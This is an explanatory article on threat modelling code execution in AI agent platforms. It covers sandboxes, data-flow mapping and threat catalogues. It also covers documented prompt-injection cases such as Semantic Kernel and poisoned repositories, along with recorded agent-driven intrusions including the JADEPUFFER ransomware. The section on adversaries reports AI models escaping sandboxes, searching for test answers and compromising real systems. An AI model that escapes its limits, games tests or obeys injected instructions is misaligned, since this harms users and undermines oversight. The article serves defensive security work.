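# Threat modelling for code execution in AI agent platforms when attackers write exploits to order

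## What code execution in an AI agent platform is

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, reading the results and choosing the next step. An agent platform is the software and services that run agents and connect them to tools, data and accounts. On many platforms, one of the tools executes programs or shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) that the model writes. Some platforms also run code that users supply. A code-execution feature is any part of a platform that runs code from either source. With such a feature, a system that otherwise produces text can change files, open network connections and start other programs.

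*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers on agent security from 2023 to 2025, and only 3.5% of them dealt with code execution. Much of the practical knowledge about it is therefore in vendors' documentation and incident reports.

### One request, from spreadsheet to answer

Suppose a sales manager uploads a spreadsheet and asks which region grew fastest. Anthropic's documentation page *Code execution tool* describes how its Claude models handle such a request. The model first decides whether code would help; it answers simple arithmetic directly. Here it writes a short Python program that opens the file and adds up the figures by region, then issues a command to run it. The platform runs the program on Anthropic's servers and returns the output to the model within the same request.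 The model then either writes another program or answers the manager. OpenAI's equivalent follows the same loop, and its *Code Interpreter* page mentions that the model can keep rewriting and rerunning failed code until it works.

Nobody reviewed the program before it ran. Its contents depended on the manager's question and on the text in the spreadsheet, some of which someone else may have written.

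So it matters where the program runs. An operating system's kernel is the core program that controls memory, files and devices, and all other programs reach them through it. A container is an isolated set of processes that shares its host machine's kernel; NIST (2017), the US standards institute, describes containers as operating-system virtualization combined with software packaging. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, so a program that takes over that kernel has still not reached the host's. "Sandbox" is the general word for any restricted environment meant to confine code. Vendors use these terms loosely. For example, OpenAI's page defines its "container" as a "fully sandboxed virtual machine", so it is worth checking which kernel the code runs on.

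A credential is a password, key or token that proves a caller's identity to another system. The spreadsheet program needs none, but an agent that files its results in a company database would need one. A network proxy relays traffic and can refuse requests to destinations its owner has not approved. Anthropic's container has no proxy in this case because it has no internet access, and the program can use only the software libraries already installed.

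### Forms of the feature

The spreadsheet example uses a hosted code interpreter, which runs on the vendor's machines. These environments tend to be short-lived: Anthropic starts a new container for each request unless the application asks to reuse an old one, and OpenAI's containers expire after 20 minutes without use. Some hosted versions offer more than Python, such as the complete Linux workspace with command-line tools that OpenAI also rents out. Code in a hosted service runs alongside other customers' code and the vendor's own systems.

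A coding agent on a developer's computer runs alongside source code, saved passwords and often a live connection to the employer's network. Such agents include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. They edit files, install packages and run tests, so they need access to the project. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains how a Claude Code user can specify which files and internet domains shell commands may access. The operating system then enforces those limits on each command and any program it starts. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code inside a virtual machine on the user's desktop. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that a typical office worker cannot judge whether a shell command is safe, so asking for approval would not protect them.

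Agents now run code they write on notebook and workflow servers, which are older than agents. A notebook server lets people write code in a browser and run it on a remote machine. A workflow server runs a chain of steps on a schedule, and some of those steps can be custom code. Jupyter, an open-source notebook server, controls access mainly with a secret token that it generates at startup. Finer controls are off by default, so anyone who logs in can do everything the server can do.

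Connected tool servers are harder to recognise as code execution because the model only appears to be calling a named function such as "search tickets". The most common standard for connecting them is the Model Context Protocol. Its specification states that tools "represent arbitrary code execution" and that the protocol itself cannot enforce its security principles, which leaves enforcement to application developers. An administrator can read a locally installed tool's code and pin its version, but the operator of a remote tool can change its behaviour at any time after the customer has approved it.

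### Why prevention cannot be the goal

Running code of someone else's choosing is a normal function of an AI agent platform. In most other software, an attacker who gets a server to do this has succeeded. Security engineers call this remote code execution, and much of ordinary defence aims to prevent it. Jupyter's developers say of their own software, "The whole point of Jupyter is arbitrary code execution." OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, accordingly calls its entry for agents "Unexpected Code Execution", as reproduced in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. The entry covers unsafe code that runs without proper isolation or review.

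Defenders can limit what running code is able to do. The spreadsheet program needs one file, some Python libraries, memory and a little time. It doesn't need the internet, other customers' files or the platform's credentials. If its environment provides none of those three, a malicious program running there can falsify the answer and corrupt a copy of one file, but it must break out of the sandbox to do more. A component's blast radius is the data, accounts and systems that a full compromise of it would expose. Limiting what code can reach works regardless of who or what causes the harm. In Anthropic's example, a credential that never entered a sandbox can't be stolen from it, whether by a user, an attacker or the model.

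Tight limits make an agent less useful. Anthropic describes the blast radius of its hosted container as minimal and adds that what the model can do there is just as limited, with no lasting workspace and no access to the user's own files. A coding agent needs both. Limits therefore have to fit the task, and they are hardest to set for the agents people most want to use.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) separates two problems that discussions of agents often conflate: what an attacker can persuade the model to decide, and what the operating system then permits. A well-behaved model can still do damage if nothing restrains its commands, and an attacker who hijacks a model gains nothing if the system blocks the action. Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a contest that pays for working attacks on current products, scored coding agents on the second problem.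 Its organisers excluded attacks that changed only the model's words and required each attack to arrive through ordinary use, such as from a web page or a code repository. Contestants still demonstrated flaws in all three targets: Claude Code, Codex and Cursor.

### The four questions

A threat model is a written account of what a system has to protect, who might attack it, by which routes, and which controls stand in the way. For the spreadsheet service, the things to protect include other customers' files, the vendor's internal systems and the manager's own figures. The routes of attack include the program itself and the text inside the spreadsheet. The controls are the container, the lack of an internet connection and the fresh environment for each request.

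Practitioners usually word the questions differently. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, asks what a team is building, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team did a good job. The 15 practitioners who wrote the Threat Modeling Manifesto, Shostack among them, use nearly identical wording. For code execution, it helps to split "what can go wrong" into who might attack and by what route, because very different adversaries can use the same route. The team still needs to ask whether it did a good job, and only tests of the controls can answer that.

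Many teams instead work from a list of known attacks, which uses a few standard terms. NIST's glossary defines a *vulnerability* as a weakness in a system, its procedures, its controls or its implementation that a threat source could exploit. An exploit is the code or technique that takes advantage of the weakness. A CVE number identifies a known vulnerability in a shared public catalogue, so everyone can refer to the same flaw.

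CVE-2024-12366 shows how such a list falls behind when each repair covers an attack that somebody has already shown. It concerns PandasAI, a library that, much like the spreadsheet agent, turns a question about data into Python and runs the result. PandasAI ran that code inside the application itself, after a filter had removed dangerous operations. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* reports that the company's security testers got past the filter through libraries it trusted. An outside researcher had publicly reported the first such problem in April 2023. The maintainers released a fix for NVIDIA's demonstration in July 2024, and in November NVIDIA sent them a new demonstration that still worked. The CVE number followed in February 2025, more than 21 months after the first report.

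That gap widens when attackers can get new exploit code written for each target. A list of known exploits won't match code that is new every time. A list of known vulnerabilities omits zero-days, the flaws that the software's maker does not yet know of or has not yet patched. Neither list covers harm that requires no flaw, such as a program sending a file it is allowed to read to an address it is allowed to contact. Blocklists of shell commands have the same weakness. In one study that Rashidi cites, a language model proposed ways around 1,709 real blocklists, and at least 69% proved fragile.

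The files, credentials and connections that the code can reach are a better foundation for a threat model than a CVE list, because they change far more slowly than exploits do. CVE lists are still the way to find known flaws, which need patching. Normal behaviour is hard to list for the reason given in *Sandlock* (2026), a paper on confining agents' code under Linux: "Agent behavior is generated, not known in advance."

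### Who or what can misuse it

The simplest adversary is an outsider who finds a server that its owner never meant to expose. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of agents run on people's own machines, cites a count of tens of thousands of agent installations reachable online and open to remote code execution. This attacker needs no account and does not have to fool a model. If the owner has switched off authentication, which Jupyter permits but its developers advise against, the attacker does not need to exploit a vulnerability either.

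A hostile customer of a hosted service has a valid account and permission to run code. They can write an attack themselves or ask the model to write it, then try to get from their own sandbox into the vendor's systems or another customer's data. Whether the user counts as an adversary depends on where the code runs. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a proposed defence that checks the requests coding agents' programs make to the kernel, assumes that the user submits a legitimate task. That is reasonable on a developer's laptop, where a malicious user would mostly be attacking their own machine. On a hosted service, the same assumption would leave the most obvious attacker out of the threat model.

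The attacker may also be someone who wrote content that the agent reads. They hide instructions in the content, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) calls this indirect prompt injection; in the direct form, the user is the attacker. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the attacker only needs to place text where the agent will find it, such as in a web page, email, document or database record. A supplier who filled in some cells of the sales manager's spreadsheet could do this.

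Estimates of how often this works vary widely. The survey cites success rates of 50% to 80% against production coding agents. Anthropic measured about 0.1% for single attempts against its Claude Opus 4.7 model, and 5% to 6% when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt them. The models and tests differ, so the figures do not contradict each other. Anthropic's figures are more useful for a threat model because they show that the success rate rises about fiftyfold when the attacker is persistent.

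Some content causes harm without persuading the model. A malicious script already in a project runs when the agent runs the project's tests. Claude Code versions before 1.0.111 could execute code from a project folder before the user had agreed to trust it (CVE-2025-59536). Users can also introduce an attack unknowingly. During an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a tester emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among its routine steps, the prompt included a request to send out the employee's cloud credentials, and the agent complied in 24 of 25 runs.

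Finally, a model may pursue its task by means nobody authorised. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a job, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. The company expects better models to make fewer mistakes but also to find more unexpected ways around restrictions. In July 2026, an OpenAI test agent broke out of its sandbox and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. McKerchar reports in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, that Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had compromised real organisations. As an adversary, the model starts inside the sandbox with whatever permissions the user granted, and its skill at writing exploits depends on which model the platform's owner chose to deploy.

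## Mapping what can reach the code and what the code can reach

The first of the four threat-modelling questions is what the team is building. For code execution, the most useful answer is a map of the programs, data stores and connections involved in running a piece of code, showing who controls what passes between them. Much of the work is tracing connections that nobody thinks of as part of the feature.

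### The worked example

To illustrate the procedure, suppose a software company sells a data-analysis agent to 2,000 business customers. They upload files and ask questions, and the agent writes and runs code to find the answers. It runs code 20,000 times a day, about ten times per customer.

Each run reads one customer's files and holds a token for the company's data warehouse, a large database where customers keep records for analysis. It installs Python packages from an internal mirror, the company's own copy of public package collections. At the end it writes a report. A preview service parses the report for display, and the company's staff open it when they check quality or help a customer.

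At this volume, if one run in 100 reads a file with hidden instructions and those instructions work 0.1% of the time, as in Anthropic's single-attempt tests, the agent would obey an attacker about once every five days.

### Drawing the map

The team lists the assets first, because they determine how far the drawing has to extend. The assets include customers' files, the warehouse tables, the token, staff browser sessions and the packages on the mirror, which every later run executes. The accuracy of the reports is also an asset, because customers use them to make decisions. Beside each asset, the team writes how many customers it would expose. One run's files expose one customer, while a tampered package could expose all 2,000. The token would expose one customer if each has a separate token, or all 2,000 if every run shares the same account. If nobody on the team knows how the company issues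 tokens, they should find out before going further.

The next step is to map the data flows. The easiest way is to follow one request from start to finish, drawing a box for each program or data store and an arrow for each transfer. The customer's question and files go to a web application and then to the orchestrator, the program that carries messages between the model and its tools. The model writes code, and the orchestrator sends it to a sandbox. Arrows lead from the sandbox to the mirror, the warehouse and the report store. The preview service reads from the report store, and the staff's browsers read from the preview service.

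Two more arrows are easy to forget. One runs from the program's output back to the model, which then chooses its next action, so code inside the sandbox can influence tools outside it. The other connects the package mirror to the public collections it downloads from, which gives the mirror an internet connection even if the sandbox has none. Logging, backups, software updates and engineers' administrative access also need arrows, although a single customer request might not use them.

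The team then marks the trust boundaries, the points where data or requests pass from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one. For each arrow, the team asks who could choose what travels along it. A customer's upload crosses a boundary, and so does a call from the model to its tools, because a model that has read a hostile file may pass on the attacker's text. Microsoft (2026) advises treating any tool parameter that the model can influence as attacker-controlled.

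The team should write down whatever it decides to trust without checking. *Sandlock* does this in a few lines. It lists the host's kernel, its own supervising program and the software that runs the agent as trusted, and it excludes kernel vulnerabilities from its threat model. That may be acceptable on one developer's laptop. But if the data-analysis company runs several customers' code on a shared kernel, a kernel flaw is a direct path from one customer to another, and the same exclusion would leave that path out of the threat model.

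Finally, the team lists the entries and exits at each boundary. For each entry, it records what an attacker could send. For each exit, it records what the receiving component can contact, then what each of those components can contact, until the list stops growing. This list is the sandbox's transitive reach, meaning everything an attacker can contact by first taking over a service that the sandbox is allowed to contact. In the example, the mirror puts the public internet two steps from a sandbox that has no direct internet access.

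| Boundary | What an attacker could choose | What lies beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer to web application | The question, the files, the form of the request | Other customers' accounts and uploads |
| File contents to model | Any text in the file | Every tool the agent can call |
| Model to tools | The code and all tool parameters | Whatever each tool can read or change |
| Running code to the kernel beneath it | Every request the program makes | Other runs that share that kernel |
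| Sandbox to package mirror | The requests it sends | Packages for later runs, and the internet |
| Sandbox to warehouse | The queries | Every table the token opens |
| Report to preview service | The entire file | The preview server and staff sessions |

### Documented ways in

Hostile customers start with access. Everyone else needs a way in, and there are documented cases of several.

The simplest way in is through an endpoint, a network address where a program accepts requests, that does not check who is calling. An agent platform has many endpoints besides its public website, such as the interface that starts code runs, a monitoring dashboard or a forgotten test server. SecureW2's *The May 2026 AI Agent Framework RCE Wave* lists five flaws in agent frameworks, all disclosed within 31 days, that allowed code execution or let callers bypass authentication. One was in PraisonAI, a framework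 for building agents. A decoy server run by the security company Sysdig recorded a scanner probing for the vulnerable endpoint 3 hours and 44 minutes after disclosure. SecureW2, a security vendor, describes the flaw as "exploited in under four hours", but a probe does not show that anyone broke in. Still, a team that patches weekly would have been days too late to stop an attacker who followed up the probe. Attackers have gone beyond probing against exposed notebook and workflow servers. Scanning the company's own addresses from outside is a better way to find exposed endpoints than asking engineers what they remember.

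Prompt injection can also lead to code execution in a place where nobody meant to run code. Microsoft's researchers demonstrated this on 7 May 2026 with Semantic Kernel, the company's open-source framework for building agents. When a user asked their hotel-finding agent for hotels in Paris, the model called a search function with the city's name. The framework inserted the name into a Python expression and evaluated it to filter the records. Text from a prompt could therefore run as code, and a single prompt was enough to launch a program on the machine that hosted the agent (CVE-2026-26030).

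The framework first checked the expression against a blocklist of dangerous names, but the list was incomplete. Version 1.39.4 of the Python package fixed this by permitting only specified kinds of expression and function call, and it keeps a blocklist as one of four layers. The attack required that the attacker could influence the agent's input and that the agent used this search function with its default settings.

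A map that starts from the tools labelled "run code" would omit the hotel finder, because its developers would not have described it as having a code-execution feature. The team has to look for every place where text from the model reaches a function that evaluates code or starts a command, including inside third-party frameworks.

Code repositories and packages are another way in, because an agent may both read them and run them. The AI Now Institute, a US policy research organisation, demonstrated this in a July 2026 brief called Friendly Fire. Its researchers took a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up locations, and added a disguised malicious program and documentation that recommended running it. They then asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to test the library's security, with each product in its automatic approval mode, in which a second AI model decides whether a command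 needs a human's consent. Both agents ran the program on the host machine without asking the user.

AI Now's researchers designed the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In some runs, Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files did not belong to the original library and ran the program anyway, which is a reason not to count the model's suspicion as a barrier on the map. The evidence is limited because the researchers reported repeated successes but no success rate, did not try to escape from a sandbox, and placed the hostile copy on the machine themselves.

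A maintainer and thieves have both put harmful content into real software packages. AI Now cites a maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing tool, who added an instruction telling AI agents to delete the tool's tests and code. Claude Code detected the instruction, but some other agents did not. The brief also cites thieves who put malicious code into PyTorch Lightning, a machine-learning library that developers already trusted. NVIDIA has shown that planting untrusted content where coding agents will read it can lead to code execution on developers' machines.

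AI Now recommends that no agent able to run arbitrary code should read untrusted data at all. The data-analysis company could not follow this advice without closing its service, which reads strangers' files and runs code on them. Its map therefore has to assume that attacks through those files sometimes succeed. The package mirror offers only partial protection. It gives the company one place to inspect or delay new packages, but a mirror that copies public collections automatically will also copy a compromised release.

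### What the threat catalogues offer

A finished map shows where to look, and threat catalogues help the team work out what could go wrong at each point. The main catalogues serve different purposes.

STRIDE is the oldest of them. Two Microsoft engineers, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg, devised it in 1999, and the name stands for six kinds of harm: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A team goes through all six for each part of the map. For the preview service, the team would ask, among other things, whether a report could make it show another customer's data, crash it, or run commands with its permissions.

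STRIDE works for any software and prompts people to consider dull failures such as missing logs. But it is much older than language-model agents, and prompt injection does not fit neatly into it. Hidden text in a file that poses as the user's instruction is a kind of spoofing and may lead to elevation of privilege, but the supplier who wrote it may have been entitled to edit the file. STRIDE's categories also don't cover the order in which an attack crosses several boundaries.

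The fifth of ten entries in OWASP's list for agents, published on 9 December 2025, is Unexpected Code Execution, or ASI05 (OWASP, 2025). Adversa AI's *OWASP ASI05*, a guide from a security vendor, quotes a definition that covers agents running code through "unsafe paths, tools, or unsanctioned package installs" to take over a host or escape a sandbox. Adversa reads the entry narrowly, including compromise of the host but not manipulation of a database through hostile queries. Its example is CVE-2024-1879, a flaw in the agent program AutoGPT that let injected template text run operating-system commands.

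On that reading, ASI05 does not cover one of the worst outcomes in the worked example. A malicious program could copy every table the warehouse token opens without using an unsafe path or a forbidden package, and without escaping the sandbox. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) has a better fit in ASI03, which covers abuse of identity and privilege. It also has entries for tool misuse (ASI02) and compromised suppliers (ASI04). A team should therefore go through all ten entries for a code-execution feature, even though only one has "code execution" in its title.

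The most detailed catalogue is *ATLAS* (2026), from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE. It describes attacks on AI systems as 16 tactics, which are goals such as gaining access or stealing data, and a much longer list of techniques for reaching them. It can describe an attack that crosses several boundaries, as in the worked example, where an attacker might use prompt injection (AML.T0051), then the agent's own tools (AML.T0053), then an escape to the host (AML.T0105), and then move on to other systems, which ATLAS calls lateral movement. The technique named Call Chains covers attackers who search agent frameworks for places where model output reaches a function that runs code, and defenders can make the same search first. ATLAS also has an entry for commands that a language model generates during an attack.

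MITRE (2026) mapped patterns of attack on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, to techniques in the ATLAS catalogue. The researchers then looked for chokepoints, the techniques on which attackers rely. This is a good use of the catalogue because a control at a chokepoint can stop several attacks at once. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), a short assessment by a software consultancy, makes the more modest case that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise.

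ATLAS is less detailed on escape to the host, the technique that matters most for a sandbox. Its entry refers to many ways of escaping but gives one example, in which the attacker changes an agent's settings so that its tools run outside the sandbox. The *Escape to Host* page in D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defensive measures, has the same description and a notice that nobody has yet defined the technique's artifacts, meaning the files, processes and other objects it affects. The ATLAS entry on lateral movement includes notebooks, model registries and training pipelines, but no package mirror or preview service. No catalogue could list every company's supporting services, so a team that starts with a catalogue and skips the map will tend to miss its own services.

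### Common mapping errors

Teams often leave supporting services off the map because customers don't see them. In the worked example, two such services, the mirror and the preview service, handle input that a hostile program can choose and have connections that the sandbox lacks. The log collector may be similar. If the code can write log messages, its text reaches whatever program processes the logs, and perhaps another agent that summarises them.

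Published threat models have gaps of this kind too, though careful ones state them. In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw with 47 attack scenarios. Their threat model covers hostile prompts, hostile content and tampering with the computer's settings, by attackers working remotely, locally or both. It excludes flaws in the agent's own software, which is reasonable for an experiment on how agents respond to malicious requests. But a company that copied the model unchanged would leave out the Semantic Kernel search flaw.

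It is also a mistake to assume that an internal service is safe because only the company's own machines can contact it. Engineers might leave the mirror without a login for this reason. But every sandbox runs on one of those machines, and the code inside may belong to a stranger, so a request's network address reveals little about who wrote the program that sent it. For each internal service on the map, the team should work out what a hostile caller could do and write down which check would stop the request.

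A sandbox boundary belongs on the map only if the team can name the mechanism that enforces it, because some maps show boundaries that nothing enforces. In the OpenClaw tests, the sandbox was a designated folder, and in the baseline runs the test system logged commands that reached outside it but did not block them. Defence against attempts to leave the folder depended largely on the model refusing, and the defence rate averaged 17% across all configurations.

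In other cases the sandbox does isolate the code, but the map stops at the sandbox's boundary. A second Semantic Kernel flaw, CVE-2026-25592, shows why that is a problem. The framework could run an agent's Python code in isolated cloud sandboxes, with helper functions on the agent's host machine to move files in and out. In the .NET version, a programming mistake exposed the download helper to the model as a tool, and nothing checked where on the host it saved files. An attacker who could inject a prompt could have the agent write a malicious file in the sandbox, then save it on the host where Windows would run it at the next sign-in. The attacker did not need a flaw in the sandbox's isolation. The upload helper could also copy the host's private files, including credentials, into the sandbox.

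Microsoft removed the download helper from the model's list of tools in version 1.71.0 and added a check on file locations. A map that extended beyond the sandbox would have shown that the helper ran on the host, that the model could call it, and that the file location was another parameter an attacker could choose.

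## Recorded intrusions driven by AI agents

Most of the attacks described so far were demonstrations by researchers. Since 2025, security companies have recorded real attackers using language models during break-ins, and several of those attackers got in through notebook servers and agent frameworks. These companies' records are the best available evidence about adaptive attackers, who change their attack according to how the target responds.

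### Malware that asks a model for commands

The first cases were crude. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes malware (hostile software) that queried a language model while it ran. APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, used one such program, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine. It prompted a model hosted on Hugging Face to generate Windows commands for collecting documents and details of the computer, ran whatever the model returned and sent the results to the attackers. Another program, PROMPTFLUX, could use Google's Gemini model to rewrite its own source code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. Its author was still testing it, and Google found that it could not yet compromise a device.

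PROMPTSTEAL used prompts written in advance and, unlike an agent, did not read the results to choose its next step. Sysdig, the company whose decoy server recorded the PraisonAI probe, first captured an intrusion by an agent in May 2026.

### From a notebook to a database

Marimo is an open-source notebook server, similar in purpose to Jupyter. Versions before 0.23.0 had a flaw, CVE-2026-39987, that gave anyone who could reach the server a command terminal without a login. An attacker exploited the flaw on 10 May 2026. In *AI agent at the wheel*, Clark (2026), who directs threat research at Sysdig, reconstructs what followed.

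The attacker searched the notebook's machine and found two credentials for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. These gave access to a store of secrets, which held a private key for SSH, the usual protocol for logging in to remote machines. The attacker used the key to log in to a bastion, a server that controls entry to an internal network. A file on the bastion contained the password to an internal database, and the attacker copied the database's contents.

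| Time since first connection | Stage |
|---|---|
| 0 min 0 s | Connects to the notebook's terminal |
| 0 min 30 s | Starts searching for stored credentials |
| 62 min 47 s | First uses a stolen AWS credential |
| 63 min 8 s | Requests an SSH key from the store of secrets |
| 66 min 46 s | Logs in to the bastion |
| 68 min 9 s | Asks the database for a list of its tables |
| 68 min 39 s | Sends the last command copying tables |

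Sysdig's headline finding is that the whole intrusion took under an hour, but its timeline adds up to about 69 minutes. Most of that was a pause after the credential search. Clark gives the length of the pause as 48 minutes in one place and four minutes in another, and thinks the attacker may have been moving the stolen credentials from one set of tools to another. Once the first AWS credential was in use, the rest took less than six minutes. Clark attributes only the stages after the initial break-in to an agent.

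The attacker needed no vulnerability other than the marimo flaw, because each system held the credential for the next one. A map that stopped at the notebook's own connections would have included AWS and missed the database, which was two credentials further on.

### Out of the container

Nineteen days later, on 29 May, Sysdig recorded another attacker using the same marimo flaw. This attacker targeted the host, the machine running the notebook's container. The container was managed by Docker, a widely used program for running containers. Docker accepts commands through a file called the Docker socket, which some owners make available inside a container so that a program there can manage other containers. Anyone who controls the socket effectively controls the host.

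*Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* (Clark, 2026) describes an agent that first surveyed the container for every way out. It tested whether it could reach a known Linux kernel flaw and found that it could not. It did have access to the Docker socket, which it used to start a new container with full access to the host and read the host's password file and SSH keys.

The notebook's container also held an access token for Kubernetes, the system that managed containers across the owner's machines. The token allowed access to stored secrets, and the agent used it to collect database passwords, AWS keys, SSH keys and a key for OpenAI's models. Clark gives no elapsed times for this intrusion.

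The escape used a socket that the owner had exposed to the container and did not depend on a flaw in the kernel or in Docker. A team that maps only network connections would miss the socket because it is a file. It belongs on the map as a direct route from the sandbox to the host.

### JADEPUFFER

Ransomware encrypts or destroys a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment. On 1 July 2026, Sysdig reported what it believes is the first ransomware operation that a language model ran from start to finish (Clark, 2026, *JADEPUFFER*). Sysdig calls the attacker JADEPUFFER.

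The intrusion began through a flaw in Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI agents and workflows. Langflow's function for checking whether code is valid did not require a login, so it would run Python sent by anyone (CVE-2025-3248). In May 2025, more than a year before the intrusion, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had listed the flaw as one that attackers were using.

On the Langflow server, the agent gathered keys for AI and cloud services, copied Langflow's database and searched the internal network, trying default passwords. It got into a file store with the default login and found more credentials there. The agent also scheduled a task that contacted the attacker's server every 30 minutes.

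The agent then turned to a separate production server that was open to the internet and ran a MySQL database and Nacos, an Alibaba product that stores settings for other programs. The agent already had the database's administrator password. Sysdig does not know where the password came from, so a person may have supplied it. The agent used a 2021 authentication flaw in Nacos (CVE-2021-29441) and tried a default signing key that has been public since 2020. It also used the database to create its own Nacos administrator account.

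The agent's login to the new account failed. Thirty-one seconds later, the agent sent a 15-line program that deleted the account and created it again by a different method. It logged in eleven seconds after that.

The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration entries, deleted the originals, left a ransom note and then deleted whole databases. According to Clark, the program displayed the encryption key once and never stored or sent it, so the victim could not have recovered the data by paying. The attacker's logs may still contain the key, however, because the agent was reading its programs' output. Either way, the victim could not count on payment working, and a threat model that assumes extortionists preserve the data they hold for ransom would not fit this attack.

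JADEPUFFER came back to the same Langflow server soon after Sysdig published its earlier report. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes a new, compiled ransomware program that targets about 180 file types, including those that hold trained AI models and their data. The agent tried and failed to download the program, then spent about five and a half minutes writing a series of scripts, each correcting a fault in the one before, until it had a working escape to the host through a Docker socket. Sysdig's description of the ransomware comes from a copy its researchers fetched from the attacker's server.

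### How observers recognise a model

In these cases Sysdig saw the commands but not the model, and Clark inferred that a model was choosing each command as the attack went along. This is a stronger claim than saying the attack was automated, since an ordinary script can also work quickly and from many addresses at once.

Comments in the code are the most noticeable sign that a model was involved. JADEPUFFER's programs included comments that ranked databases by return on investment. On 10 May, one group of commands opened with a comment in Chinese that Clark translates as "See what else we can do." People seldom annotate commands they will use once. But a comment is better evidence that a model wrote the code than that a model decided when to run it, because an attacker can have a model write a script in advance.

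Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 11 May, reported the first zero-day exploit that the group believes an attacker developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for administering servers. Its code was full of textbook-style explanations and included a severity rating that the model had apparently invented. Google therefore had high confidence that a model had helped to find the flaw and write the exploit, though it did not think the model was Gemini.

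The flaw was a logic error in which the developer had written in an exception that the program always trusted. Conventional scanners tend to miss such errors because nothing crashes, but a model can detect that the exception contradicts the purpose of the check. The attacker still needed a valid password. Google believes its discovery may have stopped criminals from using the exploit on a large scale.

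The form of the commands is better evidence that a model was in control. On 10 May, they put markers between results, truncated long outputs and discarded error messages. Clark thinks this was done to prepare the output for a model, which has to tell the results apart and can process only a limited amount of text. Clark concedes that a careful human script might have any one of these features, but bases the conclusion on all of them appearing in one 113-second session.

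Clark also argues that the attacker guessed what the database contained, because it asked for a table of credentials when nothing on the bastion identified the application. This argument is weak because the attacker had requested the list of tables eight seconds earlier and could have read the table's name there.

JADEPUFFER's repairs are harder to explain without a model. A script can only recover from failures its author foresaw, but the agent's corrections fitted each failure. For example, when the file store replied in a different format than requested, the next program read that format. The timestamps are recorded, but Clark's explanation of why the first login failed is partly conjecture.

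The most direct test for an AI agent was prompt injection by the defender. In the 29 May intrusion, an error message contained a planted instruction, and the attacker's software obeyed it by sending a request to the address mentioned. A scanner that follows every address it finds might have sent the same request, but it would not then have chosen its route out of the container based on the result of each attempt. JADEPUFFER also acted on planted text, in sessions weeks apart, although Clark does not disclose the wording.

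In the summer of 2026, Symantec researchers used a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI service to capture an attack agent's full instruction set, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*. The agent was looking for other people's models to run on at their expense. Its instructions listed about 74 tools and allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval. They leave little doubt about the agent's design, but they are not evidence that it succeeded anywhere, because the decoy did not run the agent's tools.

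Sysdig was probably watching decoys too. Clark mentions planted text and a file captured "inside the jail", and JADEPUFFER found the same Langflow server still open after Sysdig had written about it. The owner of a decoy decides what an intruder will find there, so the Docker socket and the over-privileged Kubernetes token may have been bait. If so, the cases are good evidence of what agents do with such weaknesses, but not of how often real companies have them. Sysdig's only record of the attack on the production database was the commands that passed through the Langflow server.

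Sysdig also sells software that detects intrusions, and its summaries tend to exaggerate. The nine minutes missing in May are one example. In another, Clark says the 29 May attacker took a cluster's entire store of secrets, but the published script read only one subdivision of it. Clark also called the escape techniques "textbook", while Sysdig later wrote in a summary that human attackers rarely use the same chain because it takes significant expertise.

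### Reports from other teams

Later reports come from more varied sources, including two governments, though most give less detail about each intrusion.

Google's analysts found that one criminal planned, built and ran a mass credential theft campaign in less than six hours. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that the attacker first took over an organisation's cloud infrastructure, then used an AI coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of written instructions for agents. CyberInsider dates the intrusion to the second quarter of 2026. In August, attackers compromised customers' installations of PaperCut, a program that manages office printing. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* reports that the attackers used language models to test known vulnerabilities and compile lists of targets, and that the campaign reached hundreds of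 organisations.

In November, Google reported an operation that wrote and launched exploits without a human. Its analysts had found an attacker's exposed server running a framework called exploit_agent. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) explains that the framework compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security update, looks for the flaw that the update fixed, drafts an exploit and runs it. The server also held stolen data, comments in Russian, and signs of interest in French media, entertainment and education websites.

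The analysts found the framework itself, so they did not have to infer automation from behaviour. Google's Kelli Vanderlee told Information Age that this was the first attacker her team had seen automate everything from finding a flaw to using it to gain unauthorised access. The framework's results are less certain. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google gave no number of victims and did not explicitly establish that the stolen data came from one of the framework's exploits.

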